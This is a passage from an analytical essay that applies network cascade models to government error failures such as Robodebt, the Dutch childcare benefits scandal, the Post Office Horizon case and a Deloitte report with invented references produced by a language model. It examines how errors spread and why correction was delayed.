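| Share of all nodes still working just before that point | Close to 0% | 31% |

As nodes fail, a single network shrinks gradually to nothing, whereas the pair of interdependent networks goes from 31 per cent working to none after a tiny further loss. When some nodes have many more links than others, a single network survives random failures better, but the pair is more fragile, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other that is easily cut off.

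This model describes how a loss of function spreads. It could apply to a benefits office where caseworkers can't decide claims without an AI system and the system can't run without records that the caseworkers update. It doesn't describe a wrong rule passing from one decision to another, so the abrupt collapse isn't evidence that mistakes would spread abruptly. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), which reviews this research, notes that the percolation transition is continuous in a single network.

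### What changes when the model includes electricity

Buldyrev and colleagues' model represents links but not electric current. When part of a real grid fails, the current shifts to other routes according to physical laws, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away.

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) checked how much this matters. They simulated the loss of up to ten nodes in each of 40 areas of the eastern US grid. For each simulation, they calculated how many generators the remaining nodes could no longer reach, which requires only a map of the links. They then calculated the size of the blackout with a model of how current flows through the grid.

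The correlation between the two measures was 0.48 across all the simulations and only 0.21 when the failures were random. Many failures that barely affected the map caused very large blackouts. On the map, the nodes with the most links seemed most important to protect, while in the blackout model it was the nodes that carried the most power. Averaged over many simulations, the measures showed similar trends, so the map was a reasonable guide to general patterns but a poor guide to any particular failure. The blackouts were simulated too, so the study compares a simple model with a more realistic one, not with recorded blackouts.

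Adding physics to a model can reverse its conclusion. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, removed 5 per cent of the nodes from a model of the Polish grid and varied how much of the grid had links to a communication network. In a version that modelled only the links, more coupling always made the grid more fragile. In two of the three versions that also modelled the flow of current, more coupling always made it more robust, because the control centre could detect overloads and reduce demand before they spread. More coupling did harm in the third version, where losing communication immediately shut down the local power equipment, a design that Korkali and colleagues regard as unrealistic.

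In other models, an intermediate level of coupling works best. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), raising the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.05 to 7.5 per cent cut the chance of a large cascade by 70 per cent, but adding many more links raised it again.

Links between offices can spread corrections as well as errors. A shared template can carry a wrong rule to forty offices, while a shared list of lost appeals could prompt all forty to correct it. If a model treats links only as routes for errors, cutting them will always appear to help.

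The simple models got some things right. Korkali and colleagues compared five types of network using Watts's threshold model and a model of power flows, and the networks' order of robustness was nearly the same in both. But in the threshold model, the Polish grid looked much safer and the transition was sharper than in the power-flow model.

Tests on AI agents in 2026 had similar results. Yu and colleagues' method ranked set-ups better than it predicted the size of the effects, and Singh and Pawar's formula underestimated how many errors would survive. Forecasters should therefore trust a model's ranking of two offices more than the percentage at which it predicts either will fail.

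### Online cascades that hardly spread

Online sharing allows a more direct test because researchers can often see who passed something to whom. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, Goel, Watts and Goldstein studied seven cases, including news stories and videos on Twitter, a paid calling service and an online game. They counted someone as an adopter only if that person took an action, such as posting a link or buying credit.

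Between 73 and 96 per cent of cascades, depending on the case, ended with the person who started them. Fewer than 4 per cent spread more than one step from that person, and fewer than 1 per cent had more than seven adopters. The average cascade had between 1.1 and 1.4 adopters. Under the idealised formula for average cascade size, 1/(1 − R), that implies a branching ratio R of about 0.1 to 0.3, far below the threshold of 1.

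Between 94 and 99 per cent of adoptions were within one step of a starting point, so large cascades did not account for most adoptions, whereas one pandemic can account for most cases of a disease. Even the four largest cascades spread only a few steps, and in two of them nearly everyone had copied a single user with a very large following. Goel and colleagues call this pattern broadcast diffusion. The wrong template in the invented benefits office spread in the same way, reaching 360 decisions in one step.

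In four of the seven cases, the researchers had to infer copying from who was in contact and who adopted first. This method counts some merely similar behaviour as influence, so the true amount of copying in those cases was probably even lower than estimated.

Long chains do occur elsewhere. Goel and colleagues mention an internet chain letter that seems to have passed through hundreds of generations, and email viruses that infected millions of computers. They suggest that the viruses spread further partly because nobody has to decide to pass them on. An AI drafting system that automatically retrieves old decisions may resemble an email virus more than a person choosing to share a video, so the low figures for online sharing may not apply.

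Later research found more variety in how cascades spread. Messy Matters' *This is Viral* describes a continuous range between broadcasts and cascades that pass from person to person. Every cascade in its sample became popular quickly, whatever its shape. A manager who saw wrong decisions rise steeply therefore couldn't tell from the totals whether one source had caused them all or each wrong decision had led to others.

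### Warning signs and false alarms

A system near a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Ecologists have used this pattern as an early warning. In one experiment, they gradually added largemouth bass to a small lake in the northern United States until its food web changed, and left a nearby lake alone for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

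The percolation model gives a similar warning, because the average cascade grows before R reaches 1.

Looking back at past collapses is a much weaker test than an experiment. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, point out that a system can collapse by chance when it isn't approaching a tipping point, and that its record beforehand can show the same patterns as a true warning. Researchers who study only systems that collapsed may therefore find these patterns often and overestimate how well they predict collapse. The same mistake in court is to treat evidence that would rarely fit an innocent person as proof of guilt.

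False alarms are common even in favourable conditions. In simulations for *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), two methods set to detect 90 per cent of approaching transitions had false-alarm rates of 49 and 55 per cent. Suppose that five of an agency's 100 offices are approaching a threshold. A monitoring system with the lower false-alarm rate would flag four or five of them and about 47 of the other 95, so fewer than one in ten warnings would be real.

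An office may also have too little data to see a trend. The invented benefits office lost five appeals in nine months, which is far too few to show whether fluctuations are growing.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the opposite mistake to the invented benefits office, by averaging earnings when the law required it to assess each fortnight separately. From 2015, the Department of Human Services divided people's annual income from tax records by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. People who couldn't disprove the figure had to repay money.

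The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports more than 500,000 victims.

Officials had evidence of the error before the scheme started. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records that the department's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from those staff had calculated by hand. In the same year, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to a Cabinet committee in March 2015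 did not mention averaging.

Appeals exposed the error but did not stop it. Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was not a valid basis for a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records that Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that replaced the one responsible, told parliament the tribunal had ruled against averaging in 424 cases. Few victims reached the tribunal. Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that it had dealt with only 0.05 per cent of the unlawful debts.

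The manager of the department's appeals branch had not read Carney's ruling. The New Daily (2023) reports her evidence that the branch's 400 staff could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person, although the staff also had other work. The scheme continued until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, said that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

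Each wrong debt came directly from the same formula and none led to another, so a percolation model that treated the debts as nodes would have given a branching ratio of zero. But the false claim that the scheme was lawful did pass from one organisation to another. In 2017, the secretary of the Department of Social Services assured the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, that the scheme met legal requirements, although he had not checked. The Ombudsman gave the assurance substantial weight. Both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme, and a new minister relied on it in 2018.

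This loop resembles the way old decisions can put a wrong rule back into a corrected template. However, some of the people involved were hiding the error. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

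Repairing the harm from robodebt has taken longer than the scheme lasted. The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefit claims. Under its "all or nothing" approach, parents who had made a small mistake or could not document part of their costs had to repay the whole allowance. The Independent reports that an honest administrative error could start a fraud investigation.

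DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a mother who declared an extra 30 minutes of childcare in 2010 to make up for declaring too little in an earlier week. The tax office ruled that she had committed fraud and stopped all her benefits. The family fell into debt, and the authorities placed the children in foster care. The children still had not returned home in early 2024.

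The wrong decisions came mainly from a central source, as in Robodebt. But the fraudster label could also spread, because a finding about one benefit could make a parent lose others. Network models can represent this spread only if the network includes every office that acts on the label.

Judges did not provide an independent check. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, kept approving the all-or-nothing approach even after its disastrous effects were known, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The court changed its position in October 2019 and apologised in 2021. Before the change, a parent could appeal to the highest court and face the same rule at every stage, just as the invented supervisor checked decisions against the same wrong template.

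Politicians also lacked the information they needed to step in. According to DutchNews.nl (2020), a parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020) that parliament had repeatedly received late, incomplete and wrong information, often tailored to produce a desired legal or political result. The cabinet resigned the month after the report was published.

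The number of victims is still uncertain. DutchNews.nl (2021) gave a minimum of 10,000. The committee's report led to a pledge of at least €30,000 for each affected family, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports claims, from seven people closely involved and from internal documents, that at least 20,000 people who received compensation were not victims. If the claims are right, far more people received compensation than were victims, and the repair itself introduced a large error. None of the error-correction models described earlier allows for a repair that goes wrong in this way.

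### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Faults in the software could make it look as if money was missing. The Post Office required the self-employed subpostmasters who ran most branches to make up the shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, according to the first volume of the report from a public inquiry led by Wyn Williams, published in July 2025.

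Here, too, the error came from one central system. It lasted so long mainly because the Post Office did not believe the people who reported it. A subpostmaster who called the helpline might hear that nobody else had the problem. Each branch had a link to the Post Office but few links to other branches, so subpostmasters could not easily learn that this was untrue. Progress came partly from new links between subpostmasters, after victims formed a campaign group in 2009.

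The law made correction harder because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held most of the evidence. The Post Office also investigated and prosecuted cases itself. Convictions then made later complaints seem less believable. After a jury convicted one subpostmaster in 2010, a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped the verdict would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon.

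In December 2019, the High Court found that Horizon had contained faults that could cause shortfalls. By then, the system had been in use for about 20 years. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024.

### An AI-written error in a government report

None of these three failures involved today's language models. Robodebt used simple division, Horizon was an accounting system, and the harshest part of the Dutch system was a legal rule, although the tax authority also used an algorithm to choose which claims to check.

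A small failure in 2025 did involve generative AI. Australia's employment department had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report, published that summer, cited nonexistent academic work and included an invented quotation from a court judgment on Robodebt. A university researcher noticed the false references. In October, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. Deloitte agreed that month to return part of its fee.

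This error did pass from one unit of work to another. It went from the model's output into the consultants' report, got through their review and the department's, and reached the public. No one has shown that it spread further. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed, and there is no known case of a jobseeker losing money because of the error.

| Failure | Source of the error | What passed between units | Time until the main correction | What delayed correction |
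|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | One formula | False assurances about the law | More than four years | Officials ignored rulings and hid legal advice |
| Dutch childcare benefits | One harsh rule and its enforcement | The label of fraudster | About ten years in the earliest case described | Courts approved the rule |
| Horizon | Faulty central software | Trust in earlier convictions | About 20 years | The Post Office disbelieved complaints |
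| Deloitte report | A language model | Invented references | About three months | Reviewers did not check the sources |

The AI error was the quickest to correct, but we can't infer much about AI from that, because anyone could look up the references and neither the department nor Deloitte had much to gain by defending them. If an AI system misread the law on benefits, the error would be harder to expose, and correcting it might cost the government a lot of money.

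### When people know about an error and keep it

Network models describe several features of these failures well. One formula, rule or computer system reached many people in a single step, as a heavily used template does. Reviewers who applied the same rule as the original decision-makers missed the same errors. False assurances gained credibility as other organisations repeated them. Drawing Robodebt as a network would also have shown that the tribunal's rulings had no reliable route back to the scheme's designers.

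The models are much worse at predicting what happens after someone finds an error. Suppose that each of the 424 rulings against averaging had an independent 1 per cent chance of making the department change its method. Averaging would have had only about a 1.4 per cent chance of surviving them all. It did survive, because the rulings were not independent. They all went to the same department, whose managers had the same reasons to keep the scheme each time.

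Money was one of those reasons. The Royal Commission found that officials developed Robodebt under strong pressure to produce savings. In the percolation model, an error that brings in A$751 million is no harder to remove than one that costs the office the same amount. A better model would make the chance of repair depend on who gains from the error and who would take the blame for admitting it.

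Rank also mattered in Robodebt, where a letter from the head of a department carried more weight than the tribunal's correct rulings against averaging. A network in which every link has the same strength would leave this out. So would Brandenberger and colleagues' model of hostile contributors, in which such people can add bad work but can't interfere with the checks the way the officials who misled the Ombudsman did.

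Law can hinder or help error correction. It protected Horizon's data from challenge and, for years, supported the Dutch repayment demands. But it also ended Robodebt, and the 2024 Act cleared hundreds of subpostmasters without requiring each to appeal. A model in which reviewers fix one error at a time would have predicted much slower correction.

Better detection would therefore have made little difference to Robodebt. An AI reviewer that recalculated every debt by hand-checked rules would have found what the department's own analysis had already found in 2014. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which concern what happens after a warning is raised. It called for a system to bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, for publication of the tribunal's significant first-level decisions on social security, and for a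 legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman.

An office could measure this missing step by recording whether each lost appeal led anyone to examine the rule behind the decision, whether the rule changed and how long that took. The invented benefits office would have recorded five lost appeals and no change to its template before the audit. If most lost appeals led to no change, raising the catch rate would identify more errors without removing their source.
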